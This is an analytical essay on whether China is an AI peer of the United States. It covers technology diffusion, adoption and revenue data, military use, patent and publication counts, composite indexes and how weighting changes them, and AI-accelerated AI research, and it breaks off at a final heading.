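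How widely a country uses AI could matter more than how good its models are. Suppose AI cuts the time a task takes by 30% in one country, but people use it for only a fifth of their work. That country saves 6% of its working time. If a second country's weaker model cuts the time by only 25%, but people use it for two-fifths of their work, that country saves 10%.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, covers the historical evidence. Britain led the first industrial revolution because mechanisation spread across many trades, helped by mechanics' institutes that taught engineering at night. Germany had the best chemical industry in the late 19th century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. Japan led in consumer electronics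 in the 1980s, while American businesses adopted computers more widely. Ding thinks the winner in each case had the broadest base of competent engineers, even if its rival had the best scientists.

China looks weaker when judged by its capacity to spread technology than by counts of inventions. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) found that China's average world ranking, on indicators from around 2020, was about 14th for its capacity to innovate and about 47th for its capacity to spread technology. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding blames limited adoption of earlier digital technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills.

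Those rankings predate ChatGPT, but in an interview published by the Swiss bank UBS in 2026, Ding still expected the United States to lead in diffusion. China is well behind in cloud computing, and its companies are less willing to pay for language models. It is also well behind in digitizing business records, and a firm that keeps its orders on paper can't do much with even a good AI agent.

### Objections to Ding

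Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, objects that the theory explains the past better than the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can make a reasonable guess, for example by counting how many kinds of patent mention a technology. The objection is weaker for AI than for most technologies, since people already use the same models for programming, translation and customer service.

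David Kang, another reviewer, argues that Japan failed to catch up because it was too small. China has four times the population of the United States, so it would match total American output with a quarter of American output per person. Ding answers with Beckley's measure, which counts output per person as well as total output. Japan was the stronger challenger on that measure, because its economy peaked at 71% of the American one, with output per person at 85%, while China's economy is at about 65%, with far lower output per person. But Kang is right about potential, because Japan would have needed about twice the American output per person to match the United States in total output, which was never likely.

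Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. If an AI agent can connect itself to a company's software and train the staff, a shortage of engineers matters less. This seems to me the strongest objection to the theory, though it doesn't clearly favour China, because the best agents would then also be the best at spreading AI, making a lead in frontier models more valuable.

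Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard start from Ding's premise but see China differently. According to the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, they think the usual American talk of an "AI race" hides what the two countries are competing over. They call China's strategy "diffusion-forward".

### AI Plus

The Chinese government has made the diffusion of AI official policy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, which encourages faster adoption in virtually every industry (CSET, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, 2025). "Intelligent terminals" and AI agents should reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst*, 2025).

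Ministries have also set their own targets. A manufacturing plan calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises and two or three companies with global influence (CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*). An October 2026 software plan aims to put AI development platforms into more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

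China's planning agency says that AI penetration in key industries has passed 80%. *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives that figure without defining it, and a factory with one AI camera might count the same as one that has reorganised its whole production line. The article also acknowledges that many earlier applications never got beyond sample projects. China now has more than 30 national pilot bases to help companies get past that stage.

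American figures for business use are no more consistent. A Census Bureau survey found that around 18% of firms were using AI at the start of 2026, while McKinsey's 2025 survey, which covered larger organisations around the world, found 88%. Ding told UBS that survey claims of 90% adoption are probably more misleading than informative, and prefers to look at job advertisements and token use.

Token figures have problems too. China's government reported that daily use rose from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to over 30 trillion in late 2025. Luong considers this good evidence of growth but not comparable with American data. Google alone reported about 1,300 trillion tokens a month in October 2025, or over 40 trillion a day, but that figure covers users worldwide.

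### Ordinary users

China's official internet survey counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. By June 2026 the number had passed 700 million, or more than 50% of the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The newsletter China Innovation Watch compares the December percentage with an American survey in which 54.6% of working-age adults used generative AI, and concludes that China is behind.

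That comparison is unreliable because the Chinese percentage includes babies and pensioners in the population, while the American one doesn't. China has roughly 960 million people aged 15 to 64. If all 602 million users were in that group, the share would be 63%. Some users are older or younger, so the true share is lower, and China could be slightly ahead or slightly behind.

Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025 is much less flattering to China.

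| Measure | China | United States | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in national surveys | 42.8% of the population | 54.6% of working-age adults | Late 2025 |
| Users, by Microsoft's estimate | 16.3% | 28.3% | Second half of 2025 |
| Monthly visits to the leading chatbot's website | 451 million (DeepSeek) | 5.7 billion (ChatGPT) | December 2025 |
| Industrial robots installed | 295,000 | 34,200 | 2024 |

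Luong notes that Microsoft's data cover China less well. Counts of website visits also leave out app users, and they favour American services because ChatGPT serves users worldwide while most Chinese chatbots serve China.

Most of this use is fairly simple. About 76% of Chinese users ask AI questions, the most common use, and 38% use it to work on text, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). Even widespread use of this kind may add little to a country's economic output.

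### Robots and revenue

Manufacturing is the best evidence against Ding's view that China is slow to spread technology. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half the world's total and nearly nine times the American number. But most of these robots repeat programmed movements, such as welding, and don't need a language model. China's lead shows that its factories adopt automation quickly, which is some reason to expect them to adopt AI quickly too, but it is little evidence about hospitals or law firms.

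Humanoid robots depend more on AI and are at a much earlier stage. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 of them in 2025, and that the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are experimenting with humanoids on assembly lines.

Revenue is a useful check on claims about adoption, because customers who keep paying presumably benefit. On this measure China is far behind. In 2024 the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax together earned about $75 million, while OpenAI earned about $3.7 billion, roughly 50 times as much. Epoch more recently found a tenfold gap, which is smaller partly because its comparison includes larger Chinese companies.

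Revenue understates Chinese use because Chinese models are cheaper per token and developers earn nothing when a company downloads a model and runs it itself. Even so, lower prices alone can't easily explain a tenfold gap, which fits Ding's account of weak business demand.

### The two loops

In a March 2026 paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong makes the strongest case that China can turn AI adoption into a lasting advantage. The argument relies on two feedback loops.

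In the digital loop, a company publishes a model's weights, other developers adapt the model, and their work gives everyone a better starting point for the next model. By the end of 2025, developers had published more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen, more than for any Western model family. ByteDance adapted a Qwen model to caption videos, and the result became the most downloaded model on the site late that year.

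In the physical loop, a factory installs a small model, for example to spot faulty parts. Its daily work produces data that engineers use to improve the model, and the factory can then give it harder jobs. Small models don't need the best chips, so American export controls barely affect this loop. Researchers at Nvidia estimate that small models can do routine parts of an agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of a frontier model.

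The loops connect because the digital loop supplies cheap models that factories can adapt. Luong thinks no other country has China's combination of open models, manufacturing and government support.

The digital loop has clearly helped Chinese models spread. Whether it improves the next flagship models is less clear, since Alibaba learns little about training a frontier model from an adapted captioning model. Americans can also build on the same published weights.

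Luong's main example of the physical loop is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. That is a sensible investment for one factory, but saving $1 billion a year would take more than 7,000 such factories. The data also have to reach someone who trains models, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered".

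### What downloads miss

Download counts are a poor measure of use because they only count requests for a file. A developer's automated tests may download the same small model hundreds of times, while a bank may download a large model once and use it to serve a million customers. Many of the 100,000 Qwen derivatives are compressed copies, merged models or slightly modified versions, and nobody knows how many are in regular use.

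Hugging Face's figures also miss much of the use inside China, which restricts access to the site. Chinese developers can use Alibaba's ModelScope instead. The figures don't cover closed models either, so China could lead in downloads even if the United States has a large lead in paid use.

Other measures give very different results. RAND found that American models received 93% of visits to the websites of leading language models in August 2025. A year later, according to Yicai Global, China's internet survey reported that the top six models on a global usage ranking were all Chinese. Such rankings often count tokens that developers buy through one marketplace, such as OpenRouter, where cheap models do well. These counts exclude people using ChatGPT and companies buying directly from Anthropic.

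Foreign companies use Chinese models in real products. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in its customer service. By the investor Martin Casado's rough estimate, 20% to 30% of American start-ups use open-weight models, and 80% of those build on Chinese base models. That would be 16% to 24% of all American start-ups, a remarkable share for models from a rival country. Luong gives the 80% as a share of all American start-ups, which is too high.

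This influence could fade if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. The leaders of Chinese laboratories said in 2026 that the government was not pressing them to stop, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). But Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on advanced models.

### Has AI made China richer?

There is little sign yet of productivity gains from AI in China's national statistics. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) finds that large gains have not yet appeared in the US economy as a whole either. Ding would expect this delay, since the gains from electricity and computers took decades to appear in the statistics.

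Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices will stop China from turning AI into growth. A factory that already makes more cars than it can sell gains less from making them faster, though it can still use AI to cut costs. Chinese courts have made some staff cuts harder, ruling in two cases that companies could not lay off workers because of AI.

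In civil use, China meets the conversion test's standard for influence abroad, because developers in many countries now depend on its models. It hasn't met the standard for getting richer. The United States hasn't clearly met that standard either, but its companies' much higher revenue is better evidence that customers find their models worth the money.

### What Chinese soldiers buy

Ding's theory is less useful for understanding armed forces. Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that the theory explains economic competition and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. An army can also order its units to adopt a technology, while a government has to persuade millions of businesses to do so.

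Procurement notices give some idea of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants from AI. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won the most contracts, but many of the winners were young private companies. The PLA can therefore draw on China's commercial AI industry as well as its traditional suppliers.

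Open-weight models make this easier, because a military unit can run one on a secure network without asking the developer. In 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco showed off a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support missions by itself. Researchers in Xi'an reported that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. (They showed that it was fast, which is not the same as showing that its plans were any good.)

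Chinese military researchers have also used American models. In 2024 a group that included members of the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, an intelligence assistant built on a version of Meta's Llama that was already 16 months old.

The Pentagon judged in its 2025 report on China's armed forces that Chinese language and reasoning models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones. It expected the PLA to apply AI to drones, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns.

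This is better evidence of intentions than of results. Tenders show what units wanted to buy, the most sensitive purchases never appear in public, and companies that sell to armies tend to exaggerate. Chinese defence experts have complained in journals about poor data, weak networks and systems that commanders may not trust. The PLA also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own for training or testing models.

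### What American forces use

As far as public records show, US forces use AI regularly on a larger scale than Chinese forces do. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images and other intelligence to help staff find and choose targets. It had more than 20,000 users by mid-2025. That July, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a website that initially offered Google's Gemini to about three million military, civilian and contract staff.

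Even if a country has the world's best AI laboratories, its armed forces may not be able to use their best models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the PLA could use an open-weight model without asking its developer.

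JPMorganChase judges that AI has not decisively shifted the military balance so far. It expects gradual gains in intelligence, logistics and decision-making to add up. On that view, a military that steadily improves its use of AI may gain more than one that briefly has the best model.

### When an older model is good enough

Much military work requires only a certain level of AI capability. Once a model can reliably translate an intercepted message or summarise a maintenance log, a model six months newer adds little. Drones that recognise vehicles usually use small, specialised models on cheap chips, because a frontier model would be too large and too slow to run on board.

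Delays in approving software can also matter more than the gap between laboratories. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind American ones. If the PLA installs a new model two months after its release and US forces take eight months to approve theirs, both militaries will be using models of about the same quality. Neither government publishes figures on how long its forces take.

Cyber warfare has no such threshold, because the side that finds a software flaw first can use it or fix it. In cyber tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched an American model about four months older, but not the strongest American models. Having the best model is probably a similar advantage in electronic warfare and in designing new weapons.

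Small improvements in accuracy also matter in long operations without human supervision. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. At 98% per step, the figure drops to 13%. Human checks along the way reduce this difference but slow the operation down.

China has not shown that it can turn its AI capability into military strength. It has suitable models, willing suppliers and a clear interest in military use, but almost nobody outside the PLA knows whether AI makes its units fight better. Having models that lag by a few months is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using AI for intelligence summaries, logistics or most drones, though it could decide the outcome of cyber operations.

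## Publications, patents and combined indexes

Outsiders can rarely see how well a factory or an army uses AI, but they can count papers and patents with a good database. China leads in both, while the United States leads in notable models and in how often later inventors cite its patents. The figures below come from Stanford HAI's 2026 survey. Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026) put two of China's best counts in its headline.

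| Count | United States | China | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 7.3% of world total | 17.8% | 2024 |
| Citations of AI publications | 12.6% | 20.6% | 2024 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 46 | 41 | 2024 |
| AI patents granted | 12.1% | 74.2% | 2024 |
| Citations of AI patents by later patents | 51.9% | 29.8% | Patents granted 2010–24 |
| Notable AI models | 50 | 30 | 2025 |

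### Papers and citations

A publication count favors countries with many active researchers, because it counts every paper equally, however influential. Citations partly correct for this, and the shares above imply that the average American paper is cited about one and a half times as often as the average Chinese one.

The data have large gaps. Stanford HAI counts only papers in English, which leaves out some Chinese work, and it couldn't assign 39% of the 2024 papers to any country. The American share of papers fell by three percentage points that year, but the unassigned share jumped too, so missing country labels may explain some of the fall.

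The 100 most-cited papers are a better guide to influential research. The United States had 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China rose from 33 to 41. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both. But these papers are less and less connected to frontier models. Companies working without university partners wrote 19 of the top 100 in 2022 and only six in 2024, although they build nearly all notable models. When an American laboratory stops publishing its methods, the American count falls even if the laboratory is as capable as before.

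### Patents

China received about 98,000 of the 131,000 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024. The Next Web (2026) put China's share at 69.7% of patents and 23.2% of publications, but neither figure matches the 2026 survey, and both probably come from an earlier edition of it.

Patent counts depend on how often inventors seek legal protection, and countries differ in how easily they grant it. For many years, Chinese local governments also paid companies and universities to patent their work. Frontier laboratories often prefer to keep a training method secret, since a patent would have to describe it.

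Later patents cite American AI patents far more often than Chinese ones. Ten years after publication, about 44% of Chinese AI patents have no citations, compared with 19% of American ones. But the American citation lead of 52% to 30% probably exaggerates the difference in quality. Inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, and American applicants list more references because they have a legal duty to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know about. The figures also go back to 2010, before China's patent boom, so American patents have had more time to collect citations. In cross-border citations, American filings often cite Chinese patents, much more than Chinese filings cite American ones.

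### Notable models

Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, based on advances in the state of the art, historical importance or many citations. This count is the closest of the six to frontier AI, but frequent releases can raise a developer's total. Alibaba had 11 models on the 2025 list and Anthropic had seven, which is weak evidence of whose best model was stronger.

The Next Web also reported that China's count had doubled in a year, from 15. The 15 comes from an older version of the list, and Epoch has since added models it had missed. In the updated data, the number of notable models fell in every major region, including China, between 2024 and 2025.

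### Five combined assessments

Several organisations combine counts like these into an overall judgement. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) sets out Stanford's method for ranking 36 countries by their level of AI activity. The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, scores 25 countries on AI and four other technologies. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, tracks high-impact research. Recorded Future, an American security company, gives its verdicts in words in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) scores the United States and China, and then China's regions.

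| Assessment | Components and weights | Who chose the weights | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Vibrancy Tool | Research 28.6%, economy 22.9%, infrastructure 17.1%, policy 11.4%, responsible AI, education and public opinion 5.7% each, diversity 2.9% (2024 method) | Four senior members of the AI Index team; the tool uses the median of their choices | United States 78.6, China 37.0 (2025 edition, revised method) |
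| Belfer Center's index, AI part | Funding and human capital 20% each; algorithms, computing power and data 15% each; model accuracy 10%; global role and regulation 2.5% each | The authors, drawing on research and some expert advice | United States first, China and Europe roughly level behind it (June 2025) |
| ASPI's tracker | High-impact papers, with a separate ranking for each technology | No weights across technologies | China first in 66 of 74 technologies (December 2025) |
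| Recorded Future | Funding, regulation, talent, diffusion, models and computing power | No published weights | China behind or not clearly ahead in all six (May 2025) |
| Li and Yin | Research and industry 20% each; technical performance and education 15% each; AI for science, policy and social impact 10% each | The authors, combining expert judgement and data | United States 68.1, China 59.4 (2025) |

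These results range from a large American lead to an overwhelming Chinese one, partly because the assessments use the same counts to measure different things. Stanford uses AI publications to measure research, while Rosenbach and colleagues use them to measure human capital. Recorded Future uses patents as a sign of diffusion, though a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention. It also thinks diffusion will decide which country benefits most from AI, but it couldn't tell which country was ahead.

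Some of the Belfer index's measures are very rough. It puts China first in data, but measures data by internet users and broadband subscriptions, which have little to do with training a frontier model. It measures computing power by counting machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers. That list misses most AI data centres, and Chinese operators have largely stopped entering their newest machines. Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge the problems with using supercomputers and publications as measures. Most of their data are from 2023, before DeepSeek released R1.

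ASPI's tracker is narrower. It measures research partly by highly cited papers and partly by the h-index, which is 50 for a group of papers if 50 of them have at least 50 citations each. China ranks first in 66 technologies, which is strong evidence about its research across many sciences. But most of those technologies aren't AI, and a count of first places doesn't show how large each lead is.

Several features of Stanford's tool lower China's score for reasons unrelated to Chinese models. The 2024 method counts only degree programmes taught in English as education. A third of the economy score comes from LinkedIn, which closed its Chinese service in 2023. AI patents, where China's lead is largest, make up only about 3% of the total, while policy, which includes how often legislators mention AI, makes up 11%. On the tool's separate index of economic competitiveness for 2023, China scored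 27.1 and Luxembourg 26.3, which makes that index a doubtful guide to who can build frontier AI.

China's score on the Vibrancy Tool fell from 40.2 in the 2024 edition to 37.0 in the next, while the American score rose from 70.1 to 78.6, according to AIGazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete*. That doesn't mean China went backwards. Stanford had cut the number of scored indicators from 42 to 23, as AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reported. The 2024 method also scores each indicator relative to the best and worst countries:

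$$x = 100 \times \frac{\text{country's value} - \text{lowest value}}{\text{highest value} - \text{lowest value}}$$

If American investment doubles and Chinese investment grows by half, China's score for investment falls.

### How far the weights move the result

Li and Yin publish enough detail for anyone to try other weights. Their dimension scores already include the original weights, which have to be divided out first. For example, the United States got 12.9 of a possible 15 points for technical performance, or 86 out of 100.

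| Dimension | Published weight | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 56.5 | 51.5 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 74.0 | 56.0 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 86.0 | 66.5 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 60.2 | 58.1 |
| AI for science | 10% | 71.5 | 69.1 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 89.0 | 53.0 |
| Social impact | 10% | 41.0 | 70.0 |

Multiplying these scores by new weights gives new totals:

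| Weights | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 68.2 | 59.4 | 8.8 |
| Equal for all seven | 68.3 | 60.6 | 7.7 |
| Policy's 10% moved to social impact | 63.4 | 61.1 | 2.3 |
| Policy and social impact dropped, the rest scaled up | 69.0 | 58.9 | 10.1 |
| Building models: technical performance 40%; research, industry and education 20% each | 72.5 | 59.7 | 12.8 |
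| Using AI: social impact 40%; industry 20%; research, technical performance, education and science 10% each | 58.6 | 63.7 | −5.1 |

(The first row differs slightly from the published totals because of rounding.)

Moving a tenth of the total weight from policy to social impact removes about three-quarters of the American lead. China scores higher than the United States if social impact makes up more than about 31% of the total weight and the other six dimensions keep their relative weights.

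For frontier AI, I would drop the social impact score because it reflects mobile payments, smart cities and industrial robots, most of which don't need a frontier model. I would also drop the policy score, which partly reflects how many laws and policy documents a country produces. Without these two scores, the American lead is about ten points, but someone who cares mainly about everyday use could reasonably choose weights that put China ahead.

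A country's size also raises its score on the index. China as a whole scores 59.4, but its highest-scoring region, the area around Shanghai, scores 40.0. A country can hardly be more advanced than its most advanced region, so much of the national score must come from adding up regional output. Beckley's objection to gross measures of national power applies here too.

### Adding and multiplying

All three numerical indexes add their components together. The alternative is to multiply them. With scores *x* and weights *w* that sum to one, the two methods are

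$$\text{adding: } \sum_i w_i x_i \qquad\qquad \text{multiplying: } \prod_i x_i^{\,w_i}$$

The choice between adding and multiplying scores matters most when a country is strong on one measure and weak on another. China publishes about 2.4 times as many AI papers as the United States and has roughly an eighth of its computing power. If the United States scores 100 on both measures, China scores 244 for papers and 12.5 for computing power. With equal weights, China's combined score is 128 using the arithmetic mean, which adds the scores, and 55 using the geometric mean, which multiplies them, compared with 100 for the United States under either method.

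Another weakness of adding is that the winner can depend on the scale. If the leader on each measure gets 100 instead, the United States scores 41 for papers and 100 for chips, and China scores 100 and 12.5. Adding now puts the United States ahead, 71 to 56, although the data are the same. Multiplying gives China 55% of the American score on either scale.

If an index adds the scores for papers and chips, China could offset its shortage of chips by publishing 1.9 times as many papers as the United States, but it would need eight times as many if the index multiplies them.

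Multiplying scores suits frontier AI better than adding them, because training a model takes chips, data and skilled engineers all at once. A country without chips can't make up for them by publishing more papers. Rosenbach and colleagues themselves write that limited computing power is holding back India and Brazil, which are strong in people and data, yet their formula still gives both countries full credit for those strengths.

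The size of the effect is also plausible. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times as much computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast implies a weight of roughly a half for computing power. At that weight, an eightfold advantage in chips makes research nearly three times as fast, other things being equal. A chip shortage would still slow research less than it would under a strict bottleneck, where only the scarcest input matters. Chinese laboratories can partly make up for a shortage through better methods, rented chips or distillation.

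But multiplying all the indicators in these indexes together would work badly. Stanford's tool includes the tone of social media posts about AI. The country with the most negative posts gets zero for that indicator, so multiplying would reduce its overall score to zero, even if its laboratories were excellent.

Multiplying scores also doesn't help if an index leaves out the bottleneck. Multiplying the scores on Li and Yin's seven dimensions, using their published weights, gives the United States 66.5 and China 59.0, which narrows the gap from 8.8 points to 7.5. Their index has no separate dimension for chips, and multiplying penalises the United States for its low score on social impact.

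No formula can fix an index that mixes causes with results. A model's performance already reflects its developer's chips and researchers, so an index that includes all three counts some strengths twice. The numerical indexes also don't measure how much each country depends on the other. A Chinese data centre full of Nvidia chips could earn the same credit as one full of Huawei chips, although Washington can restrict the supply of only the Nvidia chips.

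## The arguments for and against treating China as a peer

Since no index settles whether China is a peer, the label needs an argument. The case for it has three premises:

1. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.
2. A lead of a few months does not decide which country gains more from AI.
3. Chinese laboratories can stay this close for years.

If all three premises are true, the United States can't count on keeping the benefits of the best models, and China is a peer. Most public statements address only the first, which is the easiest to check but matters least to whether China is a peer.

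### Are Chinese laboratories only months behind?

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models were "a matter of months" behind (investingLive, 2026). In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. Most tests show a similar gap of four to eight months.

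People who accept roughly the same number describe it very differently. Bessent gave the estimate while dismissing a suggestion that China was catching up quickly. According to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*, he said in late May that China was second and "trailing substantially". In the China Daily article *Report affirms China's AI rise*, Cheng (2026) treated Bessent's April figure as an American admission that the lead was disappearing. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News in September that the gap was "narrow and fragile". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's boast that American AI "dominates" seems to deny the first premise, but he made it in 2025, about DeepSeek models that are now well out of date.

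Tang Jie of Z.ai raised a more serious objection at a Beijing conference in January, saying the gap might be widening because American companies have many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Unreleased models lengthen the lag only if American companies hold them back for longer than Chinese companies do. Tang has seen at least one Chinese company's unreleased models and still thought the Americans had more in reserve, which is some evidence that American companies do hold models back for longer.

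Unreleased models matter more for the second premise, because their owners can use them for research.

### Do a few months matter?

In May 2026, Anthropic's policy paper *2028* claimed that a government with a new AI capability in targeting or drone swarms could deploy it in weeks. Jeffrey Ding replied in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the ChinAI newsletter, that general-purpose technologies have never spread that fast. Electricity, for example, changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics.

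Ding also points to a small experiment at OpenAI, where three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work, and their jobs became designing environments and feedback for AI agents. An economy or an army would have to make similar changes on a much larger scale. If those changes take ten years, a six-month lead in models hardly matters.

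Cyber security is an exception, because whoever finds a flaw first can fix it or use it. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it. Ding sees some validity in this argument, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might apply to AI laboratories, but notes that the rules are unclear about who must report what.

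One reader commented on Ding's article, objecting that it barely considers whether AI could start improving itself quickly. Ding wrote the article in May, and the evidence on that point is stronger now.

### When AI speeds up AI research

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check.

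METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the old pace (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks, or because the index understated its earlier models. METR guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration.

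Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to unreleased models. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

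Suppose the leader starts eight months ahead. Its pace then doubles, while the follower's stays the same. After a year the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the follower 12, so the gap is 8 + 24 − 12 = 20 months of progress at the old pace. More generally, if the leader moves at *m* times the old pace and the follower at *f* times, an initial gap of *L* months becomes

$$G = L + (m - f)\,t$$

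after *t* months. At the ends of METR's range, the gap after a year would be about 12 months or 32.

The backward-looking lag would barely reflect this. By the end of that year, the follower would have reached the level the leader passed two months into the year, so the published lag would rise only from eight months to ten. But at its own pace, the follower would need 20 months to reach the level the leader had reached by then.

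### Leaks, copying and rediscovery

The 20-month figure assumes that the leader's acceleration does not speed up the follower at all. In each row below, the leader starts eight months ahead and doubles its pace for a year.

| What the follower does | Gap after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Lag as analysts usually measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at the old pace | 20 months | 10 months |
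| Reproduces each of the leader's models eight months later | 16 months | 8 months |
| Obtains the new methods after six months and doubles its own pace | 14 months | 7 months |
| Doubles its own pace from the start | 8 months | 4 months |

The second row is roughly what a laboratory could achieve by copying. The follower's lag stays the same while the gap in ability doubles. In the third row, the follower gets the methods themselves, through a leak, a published paper or a new employee, or by rediscovering them. The gap then stops growing but doesn't shrink.

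Anthropic said it redacted the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that the methods would be useful elsewhere, and that the company expects to keep at least some of them secret for a while. A method is also easier to rediscover than to find the first time, because once a laboratory in Beijing knows that a rival has doubled its speed by giving certain work to AI, it knows the attempt is worth making.

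As a rough check, suppose Chinese models were seven months behind in October 2025, about Epoch's average, and the American frontier then moved twice as fast as before. If Chinese laboratories had continued at their old pace, a year later they would have been 9.5 months behind. Most estimates of the lag in 2026 were shorter. To be only six months behind, Chinese laboratories would have had to improve about 1.6 times as fast as before.

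They may have done so, with help from their own AI systems and from American models' answers. Much of the American acceleration may also not have reached the models that outsiders can test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos. The internal models rule that out. Both explanations are probably partly right, and public data can't show how much each contributes.

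### Why the speed-up could favour the side with more chips

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be for overall progress to double. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study.) Overall progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, then

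$$\text{speed of research} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}$$

If computing power for experiments stays the same, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so doubling or tripling the speed of research takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, leaving ones that are harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

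The formula implies that China's disadvantage in chips would matter more if AI systems did nearly all the research. Parrack estimated that, while people do the research, a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold advantage in chips makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. If AI systems do nearly all of it, labour also depends on chips, so the same advantage makes research about 3.5 times as fast.

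But ideas also get harder to find, which slows the leader more than the follower, because the follower still has easier ones ahead of it. Whether acceleration compounds or fades depends on which effect is larger, and METR's estimate covers too short a period to tell. Cotra thinks compounding could be extremely rapid. If so, the second premise fails, because a lead of months could become decisive before either country had spread today's models through its economy. If the speed-up fades or the methods spread quickly, Ding's slower timetable is the better guide.

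### Can Chinese laboratories keep this up?

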